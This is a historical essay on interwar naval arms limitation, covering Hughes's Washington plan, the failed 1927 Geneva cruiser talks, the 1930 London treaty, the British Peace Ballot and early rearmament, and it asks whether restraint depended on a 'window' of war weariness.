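In 1919 both governments saw the problem, but neither had a plan for ending the naval race that the other could accept, and Wilson had political reasons to keep building. By the summer of 1921 Wilson was out of office, warships were no longer useful for bargaining over the League, and Congress had voted for talks. Borah's proposed cut of one half was simple, but it did not settle which ships would be cut or what would happen to those already half built. The detailed proposal came last, when Hughes, the Secretary of State, worked out the answers in secret with a few advisers before the conference met in November.

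Hughes did not yet have his plan when arms restraint gained attention, whereas Cairney and Zahariadis would advise having one ready beforehand. He had time to prepare it partly because the coming conference kept the subject on the agenda.

Kingdon's model has limits here because it explains how subjects reach the agenda of a single government, whereas a naval treaty needed favourable politics in at least three capitals at once. The model is also easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. If the conference had failed, one could have used the model just as easily to explain the failure, by saying that politics in Tokyo was not ready.

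### Hughes's numbers

The delegates who met on 12 November 1921 expected a formal opening. Harding gave a speech of welcome, and Hughes followed it with a detailed plan that listed ships by name (Harding and Hughes, 1921, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*). Hughes proposed that all three navies abandon their capital-ship programmes, scrap some older ships, and lay down no new capital ships for at least ten years. Existing strength would determine each navy's share, and cruisers, submarines and other vessels would be limited in proportion.

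Hughes began by offering to scrap 15 new American capital ships, on which the United States had already spent more than $330 million. Some were over 80 per cent complete. The table compares what he proposed for each navy with what the powers agreed, using tonnages from Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012).

| Navy | Ships to go under Hughes's plan | Tons proposed | Tons agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
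| United States | 15 new, 15 old | 846,000 | 771,000 |
| Britain | 4 new, 19 old | 583,000 | 591,000 |
| Japan | 7 new, 10 old | 449,000 | 415,000 |

Japan was also to give up eight ships that it had planned but not started, and the tonnages do not include them. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships, not the 70 in the table, apparently because it left out the four new ships that Britain had not yet laid down.

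The agreed total was about 95 per cent of what Hughes had asked for. Most changes concerned a few ships. Japan kept the Mutsu, a 33,800-ton battleship that Hughes had marked for scrapping, and gave up the older Settsu. The United States finished two of its new battleships and scrapped two old ones in exchange. Britain was allowed to build two new ships and would scrap four when they were complete.

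Hughes based his ratio on the ships that each power already had or was building, which avoided an argument over whether to base it on need or wealth. Salmond pointed out that a ratio based on need would have given Britain the larger navy, while one based on wealth would have favoured the United States. A plan this specific was also harder to refuse politely, because any government that did so would have to defend particular ships in public while the Americans were offering to destroy more tonnage than anyone else. The Spectator reported that Japan had accepted the plan in principle within a week.

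Hughes compared the Washington conference with the earlier peace conferences at The Hague. The first, in 1899, discussed arms limits at the Russian emperor's suggestion and ended with a resolution that restricting military spending was "extremely desirable". The second, in 1907, adopted nearly the same resolution. Neither had a numerical plan, though one might not have helped in 1907, because Germany had threatened to stay away if disarmament was on the agenda.

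After hard bargaining, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the Japanese navy minister, accepted a ratio of 60 per cent instead of the 70 his planners wanted, on condition that Britain and the United States did not strengthen their bases in the western Pacific. According to The National Interest, Hughes agreed because he expected Congress to refuse to fund such bases anyway.

The delegates could not agree on tonnage limits for smaller ships. Hughes had proposed that Britain and the United States each have no more than 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan no more than 270,000, with separate limits for submarines. Britain wanted to abolish submarines. When the others refused, the British delegates said they could not limit the cruisers, destroyers and other craft they would need to fight them. They said that nine or ten German submarines off the British coast had kept some 3,000 vessels busy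 during the war. But Britain had wanted freedom to build cruisers since the first week of the conference, so the submarine dispute may not have been its only reason for refusing limits.

### The terms

Four provisions of the treaty, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), shaped the next fifteen years.

- *Ratios.* Britain and the United States could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships once they had replaced their old ones, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. For the three largest navies this is a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3.
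- *The pause.* No power could lay down a capital ship until ten years after 12 November 1921, apart from the two British ships and some French and Italian replacements from 1927. New ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches.
- *Cruisers.* The treaty capped each cruiser's size and guns but not the number a navy could build, and the competition duly moved to cruisers.
- *Duration.* The treaty ran to the end of 1936 at the earliest, and two years' notice from any one power, as Japan later gave, ended it for all five.

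The treaty also provided for more talks. The United States was to call a conference about eight years after the treaty came into force to consider changes in technology, and the parties had to meet within a year of any notice to end it.

The US Senate approved the treaty on 29 March 1922, but it did not take effect until the powers deposited their ratifications on 17 August 1923, eighteen months after signing and almost five years after the Armistice. The American navy waited for that day and sent out its scrapping orders within moments of the last signature, according to a report in Utah Digital Newspapers. Britain had already made 18 old ships unfit for war and sold 17 of them, which suggests that it was either still willing to disarm or glad to be rid of the ships.

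### War weariness and the cost of the race

Harding told the conference that its invitation came from "a war-wearied world" and that the cost of armaments would be reason enough to reduce them, even without finer feelings. Salmond went further and called the treaty's main purpose financial. He wrote that the treaty had "no ethical significance", although many Americans who supported it thought otherwise. Salmond was writing for a government that had paid for one of the battlecruisers due to be scrapped, and he may have wanted to make the loss look like a practical decision.

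Budgets were under strain. The British economy shrank by 9.7 per cent in 1921, and Japan's shrank by more than 8 per cent while its navy took almost a third of the national budget. Doubts about the battleship also made it easier to give up. Lloyd George believed its age was over, and the newspaper owner Lord Northcliffe called such ships "probably useless".

Later historians have added other causes, and Global Maritime History surveys several of them. Robert Van Meter connected the conference to the American slump and to hopes that a more stable Europe would buy more American goods. Correlli Barnett blamed weak British diplomats for giving away naval supremacy. John Ferris replied in effect that they gave away little, because building by other countries would have reduced Britain's lead just as fast. If Ferris is right, Britain gave up less under the treaty than the list of scrapped ships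 suggests. The American sacrifice is harder to discount, because the United States could best afford to keep building.

Andrade, in *United States Naval Policy in the Disarmament Era, 1921-1937*, finds that disarmament conferences succeed when the underlying hostility between the powers is low. The Washington powers reduced one source of suspicion by replacing the Anglo-Japanese alliance with a looser treaty that also included the United States and France. But relations had been poor enough in 1919 for an American admiral to talk of war, and it would be circular to infer that hostility was low from the success of the talks.

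The long delay is evidence that war weariness alone was not enough to produce an agreement. People were presumably at least as tired of war in April 1919 as in November 1921, yet in 1919 their governments managed only a postponement. Between those dates, their economies slumped and they had to start paying for the new ships. Katō, who had himself won approval for Japan's programme, said that national wealth had not kept pace with naval spending and that he was at his "wit's end". The British Foreign Secretary, Lord Curzon, feared that if the conference failed, Britain would face a race it could not afford.

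The two causes are hard to separate completely, because the war had left much of the debt and taxation that made new battleships unaffordable. It had also removed Germany, whose opposition had helped to block limits in 1907. The race before 1914 had been expensive without producing a treaty, so expense alone was probably not enough either.

The chance could still have been missed. Harding might have resisted Congress for longer, or Japan might have refused to accept less than 70 per cent, as he half expected. An assassin killed the Japanese prime minister, Hara Takashi, shortly before the conference, and the talks might have gone differently if the next government had not also wanted to save money. Delay would also have made agreement harder. Hughes could offer to scrap 15 American ships because they were unfinished. Two years later, many of them would have been in service, Britain would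 probably have started building ships in response, and each government would have had more to give up.

The cost of the race therefore seems to have kept the window open, but only while the ships were still planned or under construction. The 39 months are a poor measure of how long the memory of a war keeps governments willing to disarm, because they depended at least as much on how long three governments took to decide that they could not afford to continue the race.

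## Cruiser competition and the second agreement, 1922 to 1930

Once the pause in battleship-building began, admirals who wanted new ships asked for cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, the largest the Washington treaty allowed. Britain, the United States and Japan tried to limit these cruisers at Geneva in 1927 and failed, then succeeded in London in 1930. Because the powers and the ships in dispute were the same both times, the two conferences are a good test of whether the willingness to accept limits had run out by 1927.

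### Why navies built to the ceiling

First World War cruisers normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons, according to Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, and British and American ones usually carried 6-inch guns. Britain's Hawkins class displaced 9,750 tons and carried 7.5-inch guns, because the Royal Navy wanted it for long searches for German commerce raiders. American officers in wartime London admired the design. By 1920 the US Navy planned to build ten scout cruisers of 10,000 tons, and in December 1921 Hughes proposed the treaty's limits on the advice of the General Board, a group of senior officers who advised on ship design. The limits therefore roughly matched the largest cruisers that any of the leading navies had in mind, and those navies gave up very little by accepting them.

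With no limit on numbers, each navy had a reason to build up to the ceiling. A cruiser stayed in service for about twenty years and might have to fight the largest a rival could build. Admiral Andrew Long of the General Board told a congressional committee in 1928 that even a 10,000-ton cruiser with 6-inch guns would have no chance against a similar ship with 8-inch guns. British gunnery officers reasoned similarly.

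The Americans also needed long-range cruisers because they expected any war with Japan to involve long voyages across the Pacific, where they had few bases and had agreed not to fortify those in the west. The General Board wanted cruisers that could travel 10,000 miles and reach 35 knots, which meant large fuel tanks and engines. It also doubted that Congress would pay for many small ships.

The case for the bigger gun was weaker. A 6-inch shell weighed 100 pounds and sailors could load it by hand, but an 8-inch shell weighed 250 pounds and had to be loaded by machinery, which was slower. The board's own studies found that the 8-inch gun would score fewer hits, though each would do more damage. A 10,000-ton cruiser with 8-inch guns, engines and fuel also had little weight left for armour. In 1926 the controller of the British Admiralty complained that his newest cruisers had too much gun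 and too little protection. Admiral David Beatty, the head of the Royal Navy, told ministers that the treaty had forced Britain to build such ships.

### The first treaty cruisers

None of the five powers laid the keel of a treaty cruiser within a year of signing the treaty in February 1922, although it is often said that all five were building them by then.

| Navy | First 10,000-ton treaty cruiser | Laid down | Time since signature |
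|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Berwick | September 1924 | 2 years 7 months |
| Japan | Myoko | October 1924 | 2 years 9 months |
| France | Duquesne | October 1924 | 2 years 9 months |
| Italy | Trento | February 1925 | 3 years |
| United States | Pensacola | October 1926 | 4 years 9 months |

The claim may come from two smaller Japanese cruisers, the Furutaka and the Kako, begun in late 1922. They had guns of about 8 inches but were designed to displace only about 7,000 tons. Fanning writes that Japan began its 10,000-ton ships in 1923, but that is probably the date of the programme, not of the first keel. The claim is closer to the truth if counted from August 1923, when the treaty took effect, since every power except the United States began building 10,000-ton ships within the next eighteen months.

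Planning began before building, and each navy used the others' plans to justify its own. In 1923 the British naval staff recommended seventeen 10,000-ton cruisers, and Japan was planning four. The U.S. Navy's General Board then asked for sixteen.

Congress was reluctant to spend money on the navy. In 1922 a House subcommittee had tried to cut the navy's budget by $100 million and its personnel from 100,000 to 65,000. But relations with Japan worsened in 1924, when a new American law excluded Japanese immigrants, and officers reported that four battleships had broken down on manoeuvres that spring. The House voted for eight cruisers of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns in late May, and the Senate followed in December.

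This authorised the ships but provided no money to build them. Many members of Congress still hoped that another conference would make them unnecessary, and President Calvin Coolidge, who had succeeded Harding, did not want to start immediately. Builders laid the Pensacola's keel almost two years later.

Winston Churchill, Britain's chancellor of the exchequer, argued that the country could not afford both more cruisers and welfare reform. The prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, feared that the navy minister would resign, and in 1925 he largely gave the Admiralty what it wanted.

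By February 1927 Britain had 48 cruisers in service and 14 under construction or funded, according to official figures in Szudarek's *The British Government and the Naval Disarmament Conference in Geneva (1927)* (2014). Japan had 33 and 6, and the United States had 32 and 5. The American figure overstates American strength, because many of those ships dated from 1893 to 1908 and were too slow for a modern fleet.

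### The demands at Geneva

On 10 February 1927, Coolidge invited the other four powers to a new conference. He wanted to extend the 5:5:3 battleship ratio to all other classes of warship and avoid the cost of a cruiser programme. France and Italy declined. France wanted to negotiate over land, sea and air forces together, and it feared having to accept equality with Italy in smaller ships, as it had in battleships.

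The three remaining powers met on 20 June without any preliminary talks. The Admiralty had secretly prepared proposals and hoped to surprise the Americans, as Hughes had surprised everyone at Washington. Baldwin forbade Lord Robert Cecil, one of the British delegates, to tell the Americans in advance. But the British asked for more cruisers than anyone expected, whereas Hughes's surprise had worked because he offered to scrap American ships.

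The table shows what each government proposed for cruisers. The Japanese figures date from July and cover cruisers and destroyers together.

| Allowance for | American proposal | British proposal | Japanese proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 250,000–300,000 tons | 47 ships | 450,000 tons |
| Britain | 250,000–300,000 tons | 70 ships, about 600,000 tons | 450,000 tons |
| Japan | 150,000–180,000 tons | 21 ships | 300,000 tons |

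The British figures were the naval staff's estimates of what each power needed. The staff allowed five cruisers for every three battleships, which gave Britain 25 for its fleet of 15, and added 45 to protect trade. Admiral Jellicoe, who had commanded the British fleet at Jutland, told the conference that about 12 of those 45 would be refitting or refuelling at any time. The other 33 would have to cover 80,000 miles of sea routes, roughly one ship for every 2,500 miles. He admitted that raiders would still get through, and Fanning points out that this suggested no number would be enough.

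Britain proposed that only 15 of its 70 cruisers be heavy ships, of 10,000 tons with 8-inch guns, and that the other 55 be smaller. It was willing to apply the 5:5:3 ratio to heavy cruisers, but wanted future light cruisers limited to 7,500 tons and 6-inch guns, with each navy free to build as many as it needed.

The Americans were dismayed because they had come to reduce cruiser fleets, and Britain had only about 380,000 tons of cruisers built or under construction. Japan also thought Britain's proposed figure too high. It wanted a pause in new programmes and a larger share than the 60 per cent it had accepted for battleships. Its July proposal would have given it two-thirds of the British or American tonnage.

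### Why Britain and the United States could not agree

On 5 July the Americans raised their maximum to 400,000 tons for each of the two largest navies but reserved the right to build 25 heavy cruisers. If Britain matched those 25, it would have 150,000 tons left, enough for 20 light cruisers of 7,500 tons, which would bring its total to 45 ships instead of 70. If it kept all 70 within the limit, they would average about 5,700 tons each and many would be no match for the American ships. William Bridgeman, the navy minister who led the British delegation, called the offer an ultimatum.

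The two countries also disagreed about what equality meant. The Americans wanted the right to a navy as large as Britain's, partly because the British blockade had obstructed their trade during the war. The British thought they needed more cruisers than the Americans because their empire was scattered and they imported food. Churchill told the Cabinet that there could be no real parity between a power whose "navy is its life" and one whose navy was for prestige.

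Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary, feared that equality would make the British target impossible to meet. If the United States built 70 cruisers, Japan would demand perhaps 50, and the Admiralty would then say that 70 British cruisers were too few. Some of the British figures depended on what other powers built, though the Admiralty presented its requirement for trade protection as absolute.

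British statements on parity were inconsistent. The previous autumn, Beatty had told Admiral Hilary Jones, an American delegate, that Britain accepted equality in all classes. Bridgeman told the press on 29 June that Britain did not dispute the American claim. Within days Beatty told the Cabinet that parity applied to battleships and that the Admiralty would consider it for heavy cruisers, but not for the light cruisers that protected trade. American officials thought that Britain had gone back on its word.

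Gun size was the last obstacle. Britain had several dozen merchant ships that could carry 6-inch guns in wartime, so a rule limiting most cruisers to 6-inch guns would have favoured it. The Americans wanted to put 8-inch guns on any cruiser they built.

British and Japanese delegates worked out a compromise by 17 July. Britain and the United States would each have 500,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers, and Japan 325,000. The two larger navies would have 12 heavy cruisers each and Japan 8, and all new light cruisers would carry 6-inch guns. The American delegates recommended rejecting the compromise. Baldwin's Cabinet called its delegates home and decided to insist on the 6-inch gun, although Cecil threatened to resign. Coolidge refused to change the American plan. The conference broke up on 4 August, even though the technical experts had already agreed on the maximum size, guns and age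 of destroyers and submarines.

### The blame

During the conference, Coolidge told his secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, to take a firm line and "let blame fall where may". Each government tried to blame the other. Szudarek finds that the British sought a common position with Japan so that the Americans would appear responsible if the talks collapsed. British delegates also complained about hostile American newspapers and about William Shearer, a lobbyist who posed as a journalist and worked for three American shipbuilders. Kellogg blamed the British demand for so many cruisers.

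Some of the harshest criticism came from within the two governments. Cecil resigned from the Cabinet within days because he believed his colleagues had wasted a chance to make war less likely. The American vice president, Charles Dawes, publicly criticised the State Department's preparations.

Downs's idea that resistance grows among the people who would lose out fits Geneva quite well. Shearer's employers had orders worth up to $54 million at stake, though Fanning doubts that Shearer affected the negotiations much. Naval officers had more influence. Admiral Frank Schofield, an American adviser, said he would rather break up the conference than sacrifice national interests, and he helped stop the American delegates from offering concessions. On the British side, Beatty and Churchill persuaded the Cabinet to hold firm.

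Their political superiors could have overruled them, as Hughes had overruled his advisers in 1921. Coolidge was popular, the American economy was booming and he had little need for a diplomatic success. Baldwin was more interested in unemployment and reforming the House of Lords. Szudarek thinks most British ministers believed a breakdown would do less harm than accepting the American terms. Fanning suggests that fading memories of the war may also have made the leaders less eager to settle, but admits that the root cause is hard to know.

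### A bad compromise and a bigger American navy

Britain next negotiated with France, and in the summer of 1928 the two governments proposed limiting heavy cruisers and large submarines but not cruisers with 6-inch guns or small submarines. The proposal would have given Britain the freedom it had wanted at Geneva while restricting the heavy cruisers that the Americans preferred. Jones compared it to closing a barrel's tap and leaving the bunghole open.

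Some British officials had predicted that Washington would refuse. The United States rejected the proposal in September, and many Americans suspected a secret alliance.

In August 1928 governments signed the Kellogg-Briand Pact, renouncing war as a policy. The pact is poor evidence that the window for arms restraint was open, because it required no government to give up ships and left them all free to fight in self-defence. Kellogg supported a larger navy while negotiating it.

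After the Geneva conference failed, the US Navy asked Congress for 71 ships at a cost of $725 million, including 25 heavy cruisers. Peace groups campaigned against the plan, and congressmen received many letters and telegrams. The House Naval Affairs Committee then replaced it with a bill for 15 heavy cruisers and one aircraft carrier. Charles Abernethy, a North Carolina congressman, told the House that he would have voted against any new ships if the conference had not failed. The Senate passed the bill in February 1929, and it became that year's cruiser act. The act called for work to begin on five cruisers a year for three years, and it also invited the president to seek another disarmament conference.

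Public pressure helped to cut the original request by more than three-quarters, so the act does not prove that the Americans had lost interest in restraint. Britain had meanwhile cancelled or postponed three cruisers, partly to save money. Both governments were willing to build less than their admirals wanted but could not agree on a limit. The act also gave the Americans something to bargain with, which they had lacked at Geneva, when most of their new cruisers existed only as plans.

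### Hoover and MacDonald

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald replaced Baldwin a few months later. Hoover was a Quaker who disliked military spending, and MacDonald wanted better relations with the United States. Before MacDonald took office, Hugh Gibson, who had led the American delegation at Geneva, proposed a *yardstick* for comparing cruisers. It would take account of factors such as displacement and gun size, so that many small British cruisers might count as equal to fewer, larger American ones. The two governments never agreed on a formula, but the idea got them talking again.

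They also agreed that politicians should negotiate, with naval officers as advisers. MacDonald accepted equality in cruisers and lowered the British requirement from 70 to 60, then to 50. He also postponed two cruisers. By September the largest remaining difference was over heavy cruisers. The General Board wanted 21 for the United States, and the British would accept at most 18.

MacDonald visited the United States in early October and spent part of the week with Hoover at a camp on the Rapidan river in Virginia. They made progress on other ships but did not agree on the three disputed cruisers. MacDonald also won over much of the American public. On 7 October Britain invited the Washington powers to a conference in London.

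That date precedes the New York stock market crash of late October, so the crash cannot have been the shock that reopened negotiations. Both governments were already trying to save money, and the slump may have made them keener to finish the deal. Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), an essay on a naval history blog, treats the economic collapse as one of two main reasons for the treaty's success, along with the determination not to repeat Geneva. But the Depression also made naval orders more attractive to shipyard workers, and Fanning finds that this made disarmament less popular.

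### The London treaty

The conference opened in January 1930. Hoover sent senior politicians, led by Henry Stimson, the secretary of state, and chose Admiral William Pratt as their main naval adviser. Pratt was one of the few American admirals who favoured limits. He thought cruisers with new, faster-firing 6-inch guns could do much of the fleet's work, and he helped persuade the delegates to accept 18 heavy cruisers. The delegates also feared that if they demanded 21, Japan would ask for more, and then Australia and New Zealand would too. The rest of the General Board later testified against Pratt.

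Agreement with Japan took longer because Japan wanted 70 per cent of American strength in heavy cruisers and the Americans offered about 60. Senator David Reed and the Japanese ambassador, Matsudaira Tsuneo, reached a compromise by delaying American ships. The United States could have 18 heavy cruisers but would not begin the last three until 1933, 1934 and 1935, so Japan would have roughly the share it wanted until the treaty expired in 1936.

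The three powers signed a treaty on 22 April 1930 that set the following cruiser limits. The treaty classed a cruiser as heavy if its guns were larger than 6.1 inches.

| Limit | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| All cruisers, tons | 323,500 | 339,000 | 208,850 |

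Britain and the United States were nearly equal in total tonnage, but each had more of the type it preferred. Japan was allowed 70 per cent as much tonnage as the United States in light cruisers and destroyers, and equal tonnage in submarines. The British total was more than 40 per cent below the figure that had shocked the Americans in 1927.

How much each power gave up is less clear. Fanning thinks the treaty restricted them only a little, since it let the Americans enlarge their cruiser fleet. But Congress had authorised 23 heavy cruisers in the two acts, so the limit of 18 meant dropping five. Japan agreed to build no more heavy cruisers before 1936 while the United States caught up. All three powers also agreed to retire older battleships, which left the United States and Britain with 15 each and Japan with 9, according to Naval Gazing. Because these were real concessions, the treaty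 meets the definition of a restraint window better than the 1936 agreement does.

Britain's main loss was its position as the leading naval power. Hall concludes that the naval treaties let Britain yield supremacy to the United States gracefully by calling the change "parity".

France and Italy signed other parts of the treaty but refused the cruiser limits. Italy demanded equality with France, which would not grant it. France also wanted Britain to promise help if another power attacked it, but neither Britain nor the United States would give such a guarantee. The three larger naval powers therefore added a clause that let any of them build more if an outside power's programme threatened them.

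### One window or several

On one reading, the window opened by the war had closed by 1927. The fear of bankruptcy that had pushed governments towards the Washington treaty had eased, the war was receding into the past, and leaders let their admirals decide what was acceptable. After the talks collapsed, the United States began a larger building programme, as one would expect if governments were no longer willing to limit their navies.

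This reading explains the London treaty badly. Memories of the war were presumably fainter in 1930 than in 1927, and no new war had revived them. The stock-market crash came too late to explain the invitation. The failure at Geneva alarmed peace groups and made a naval race look likely, but if it counts as a second shock, almost any setback could open a new window. The claim that windows close on a predictable schedule would then mean little.

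The other reading is that there was never a single window. Governments could agree when leaders wanted a treaty enough to overrule their navies and the terms suited each side, as in 1922 and 1930. The Geneva proposals support this reading, because the two sides were already close on destroyers and submarines. So does the 1930 cruiser deal, which gave both countries most of the ships they expected to build.

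The leadership explanation fits France and Italy less well. Both had accepted burdensome limits in 1922, but neither took part in the 1927 conference or accepted cruiser limits in 1930, despite changes of government in Paris. For these two countries, the window does seem to have closed and stayed closed. The explanation is also too easy to apply after the event, since one can attribute any success to good leadership and any failure to its absence.

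The Washington treaty partly explains why the new leaders returned to naval limits in particular, which the change of leaders does not. The treaty had given the powers a ratio to start from, and it required a conference in about 1931, when most of the pause in battleship-building would also end. Governments had to decide by then what to build, whether or not the public was still worried about war. Japan's navy minister, Okada Keisuke, told Stimson in early 1929 that he would rather hold the conference in 1930, so that Japan could design its next ships sooner.

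For Britain, the United States and Japan, the second reading fits better. The Geneva conference shows that they could not agree on those terms that summer, but it is weaker evidence than it first appears that they were no longer willing to accept limits. However, the London treaty does not show that they would have negotiated again without the 1922 agreement, which they had signed while the war was still recent.

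## Anti-war feeling, British rearmament and the end of naval limits, 1931 to 1937

The London treaty of 1930 was the last agreement in which Britain, the United States and Japan limited the size of their fleets. In September 1934, almost sixteen years after the Armistice, Japan decided to leave the treaty system, and the limits expired at the end of 1936. In Britain, where the evidence is best, anti-war feeling was still strong and had just produced one of the largest political campaigns in the country's history. This suggests that restraint did not end because people lost interest in preventing war.

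### Anti-war feeling before the Peace Ballot

Britain had no regular opinion polls until 1937, so evidence of public opinion before then comes from treaties, books, debates and elections. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928 shows that leaders expected voters to like the idea of renouncing war, but it doesn't show what voters would have given up for it. The US Senate approved the pact by 85 votes to 1 in January 1929 and passed a bill to build cruisers three weeks later.

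Books and plays about the war became popular at about the same time. R. C. Sherriff's play *Journey's End* opened in London in December 1928. Erich Maria Remarque's novel *All Quiet on the Western Front* came out in Germany in January 1929 and sold about 2.5 million copies within eighteen months, and Robert Graves published his memoir *Goodbye to All That* later that year. Interest in the war rose steeply ten years after it ended, which a formula for steadily fading attention would not predict. But sales figures don't show why people bought the books. Some readers were grieving, and some wanted a good story. Sherriff denied that he had written his play as propaganda for peace.

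On 9 February 1933 the Oxford Union, a student debating society, voted by 275 to 153 that it would not fight for "King and Country" in any circumstances. The voters were a few hundred students at the end of an entertaining debate, but newspapers treated the result as the view of a whole generation. Many men of their age volunteered in 1939.

In the East Fulham by-election of October 1933, eleven days after Germany walked out of the world disarmament conference, the Labour candidate, John Wilmot, campaigned for peace and turned a Conservative majority of 14,521 into a Labour majority of 4,840. Stanley Baldwin, the Conservative leader, later attributed the defeat to pacifism. Historians have doubted this, because the candidates also argued about housing and unemployment, and the Conservatives had won the seat in the unusual landslide of 1931. But a politician who believes rearmament loses elections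 will be cautious about it even if he has misread the voters.

### The Peace Ballot

The best evidence comes from the Peace Ballot, an unofficial referendum that the League of Nations Union and other societies ran from November 1934 to June 1935. Its chairman was Lord Cecil, who had resigned from Baldwin's Cabinet after the Geneva conference. According to The National Archives' *Votes for Peace*, about half a million volunteers delivered forms to people's homes and collected them, and one speaker told Baldwin that most of them were women.

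The table gives the results from the first 11,087,660 forms, taken from *The Peace Ballot* (Ashley and Cecil, 1935). The last column includes people who signed a form but left that question blank.

| Question | Yes, as a share of yes and no answers | Yes, as a share of all forms |
|---|---|---|
| Should Britain stay in the League of Nations? | 97.0% | 96.0% |
| Should all countries reduce armaments by agreement? | 92.5% | 90.7% |
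| Should all countries abolish military and naval aircraft by agreement? | 85.0% | 82.6% |
| Should an international agreement ban making and selling arms for private profit? | 93.1% | 90.2% |
| Should other nations use economic measures to stop an attacker? | 94.1% | 86.8% |
| Should they use military measures if necessary? | 74.2% | 58.6% |

Late returns raised the total to 11,627,765, or about 38 per cent of the 30.5 million people over 18 the organisers thought were eligible. That was a large response for a private campaign, but the voters were not a random sample. People who disliked the League had less reason to fill in the form, and the organisers kept no records of who voted, as the Churchill Archives Centre points out. Turnout also depended heavily on local volunteers, and ranged from under 8 per cent in the lowest constituency to 86.6 per cent in Montgomery, in Wales.

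Some evidence suggests that the answers did not depend much on turnout. Wales had the best local organisation, and turnout there passed 60 per cent in thirteen constituencies, while turnout in London was only 29 per cent. On military measures, the most divisive question, 70 per cent of definite answers in Wales were in favour, compared with 69 per cent in London. If only enthusiasts had voted in London, one might expect a larger difference.

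The bigger problem is that the organisers asked nothing about British rearmament. Their two questions on reducing weapons were about what all countries should do by agreement. Someone could answer yes to everything and still want a larger British air force until other governments agreed to disarm. The last question even implied that Britain would have forces to send. Baldwin told the House of Commons in July that about 6¾ million people had said yes to military measures in answer to that question (Hansard, 1935). That was a clear majority of those who answered, but only about 22 per cent of the adults who could have voted.

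The ballot therefore combined several kinds of opposition to war. The historian Martin Ceadel distinguishes *pacifists*, who reject all war, from *pacificists*, who believe that political reform can eventually end war but accept force until then. Most respondents seem to have been closer to the second group. On the military question, 2.26 million people said no and almost exactly as many left it blank. The organisers classed fewer than 17,000 answers as Christian pacifist. Some of those who said no were probably pacifists too, while others may have wanted Britain to stay out of foreign conflicts.

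Support for military measures rose slightly during the campaign, from 70.2 per cent of definite answers in the first million forms to 74.5 per cent in mid-May, while support for abolishing air forces fell from 87.1 to 84.9 per cent. These changes may have been a reaction to Germany's announcements in March that it had an air force and would reintroduce conscription. But the forms came from different districts at different times, so the percentages could have shifted without anyone changing their mind.

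The returns from arms-making towns offer a small test of Downs's claim that opposition comes from the people who would lose out. In Barrow-in-Furness, where many families depended on the shipyard, about 90 per cent of definite answers favoured a ban on private arms profits. In Sheffield, which made armour and guns, 88 per cent did. Opposition was higher than the national 7 per cent, as Downs would have expected, but still very low. However, the ban would not have required much sacrifice from workers, because they could have made the same weapons in state factories.

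The Peace Ballot is strong evidence that millions of people still cared about preventing war, although it can't show how many opposed rearmament. Most respondents had to read six questions and sign their names, and many volunteers gave up evenings to collect forms. The campaign itself drew attention to the subject, so it may have created some of this interest.

### The war-weariness hypothesis

Claims about the interwar years often rely on a more general idea, that countries which have just fought a war are less likely to fight another for some years. Levy and Morgan (1986), in *The War-Weariness Hypothesis*, tested this with wars between great powers from 1500 to 1975 and examined how much time passed between wars.

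The second test compares the gaps between wars with the gaps expected if earlier wars had no effect. If new wars begin at a constant rate of λ per year, the gaps follow an exponential distribution, in which the share longer than t years is e^(−λt). If λ were 0.05, for example, about 22 per cent of gaps would be shorter than five years and 39 per cent shorter than ten. War-weariness should make short gaps rarer than this, because the risk would be low just after a war and rise as people forgot it.

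The actual gaps were consistent with the exponential distribution. Levy and Morgan also found that fighting a great-power war did not make a state less likely to enter another. They found the same for more serious wars and for the largest wars, which involved most of the great powers, and the pattern did not change over the five centuries. Other researchers have had mixed results, and some now expect weariness only after a series of defeats.

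This finding is a serious problem for the assumption that memories of a war hold governments back for a predictable number of years. It is weaker evidence about windows for arms restraint, because staying out of a war is different from agreeing to scrap ships. A population can be desperate for peace and still be attacked, or have a government that ignores it, and for most of those five centuries ordinary people had little influence over foreign policy. The finding is also an average over many wars, so the First World War could have been an exception in Britain, where there were clear signs of weariness.

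### The Ten Year Rule and British rearmament

In August 1919 the British Cabinet told the armed services to plan their budgets on the assumption that the empire would fight no major war for ten years. This assumption became known as the Ten Year Rule. At first the ten years had a fixed end, but in July 1928 Churchill, then chancellor of the exchequer, persuaded ministers to restart the period every day, so the rule would stay in force until they decided otherwise.

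Japanese troops began to occupy Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931, and fighting spread to Shanghai early the next year. In March 1932 the service chiefs asked ministers to drop the rule. Hall recounts that the chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, replied that it was a "working hypothesis" rather than a prophecy, and that it spared the services from preparing for dangers that were remote or that Britain could not afford to meet. The Foreign Office sided with the services, and the Cabinet abandoned the rule while noting how bad the country's finances still were. The defence estimates sent to Parliament the next month were the lowest between the wars.

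Ministers took another twenty months to order a list of what the services lacked. In November 1933, soon after Germany left the disarmament conference and the League, Chamberlain accepted that the balance between financial and military risks had shifted somewhat. The Cabinet then set up the Defence Requirements Sub-Committee, made up of the three service chiefs, the top officials of the Treasury and Foreign Office, and the Cabinet secretary. Hall dates the start of British rearmament to this decision, although ministers spent the next two years arguing about how far to rearm.

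The officials disagreed about which enemy mattered most. The service chiefs put Japan first. Robert Vansittart of the Foreign Office thought Japan would attack only if Britain was already fighting elsewhere, so he wanted Britain to deter Germany first. Warren Fisher of the Treasury went further and wanted a deal with Japan, which would also spare Britain the cost of seventy cruisers. Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted a fleet that could face Japan and the strongest European navy at the same time.

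In June 1934 Chamberlain told ministers that the proposals were "impossible to carry out". He wanted to reduce the navy's repair and supply programme from £21.1 million to £13 million and its five-year shipbuilding programme from £67 million to £55.5 million. The second cut would have left about £11 million a year for shipbuilding. The navy had already committed £11.9 million for 1935–36 and £9.8 million for 1936–37 to ships it had ordered earlier, so there would have been almost no money for new ships in those two years.

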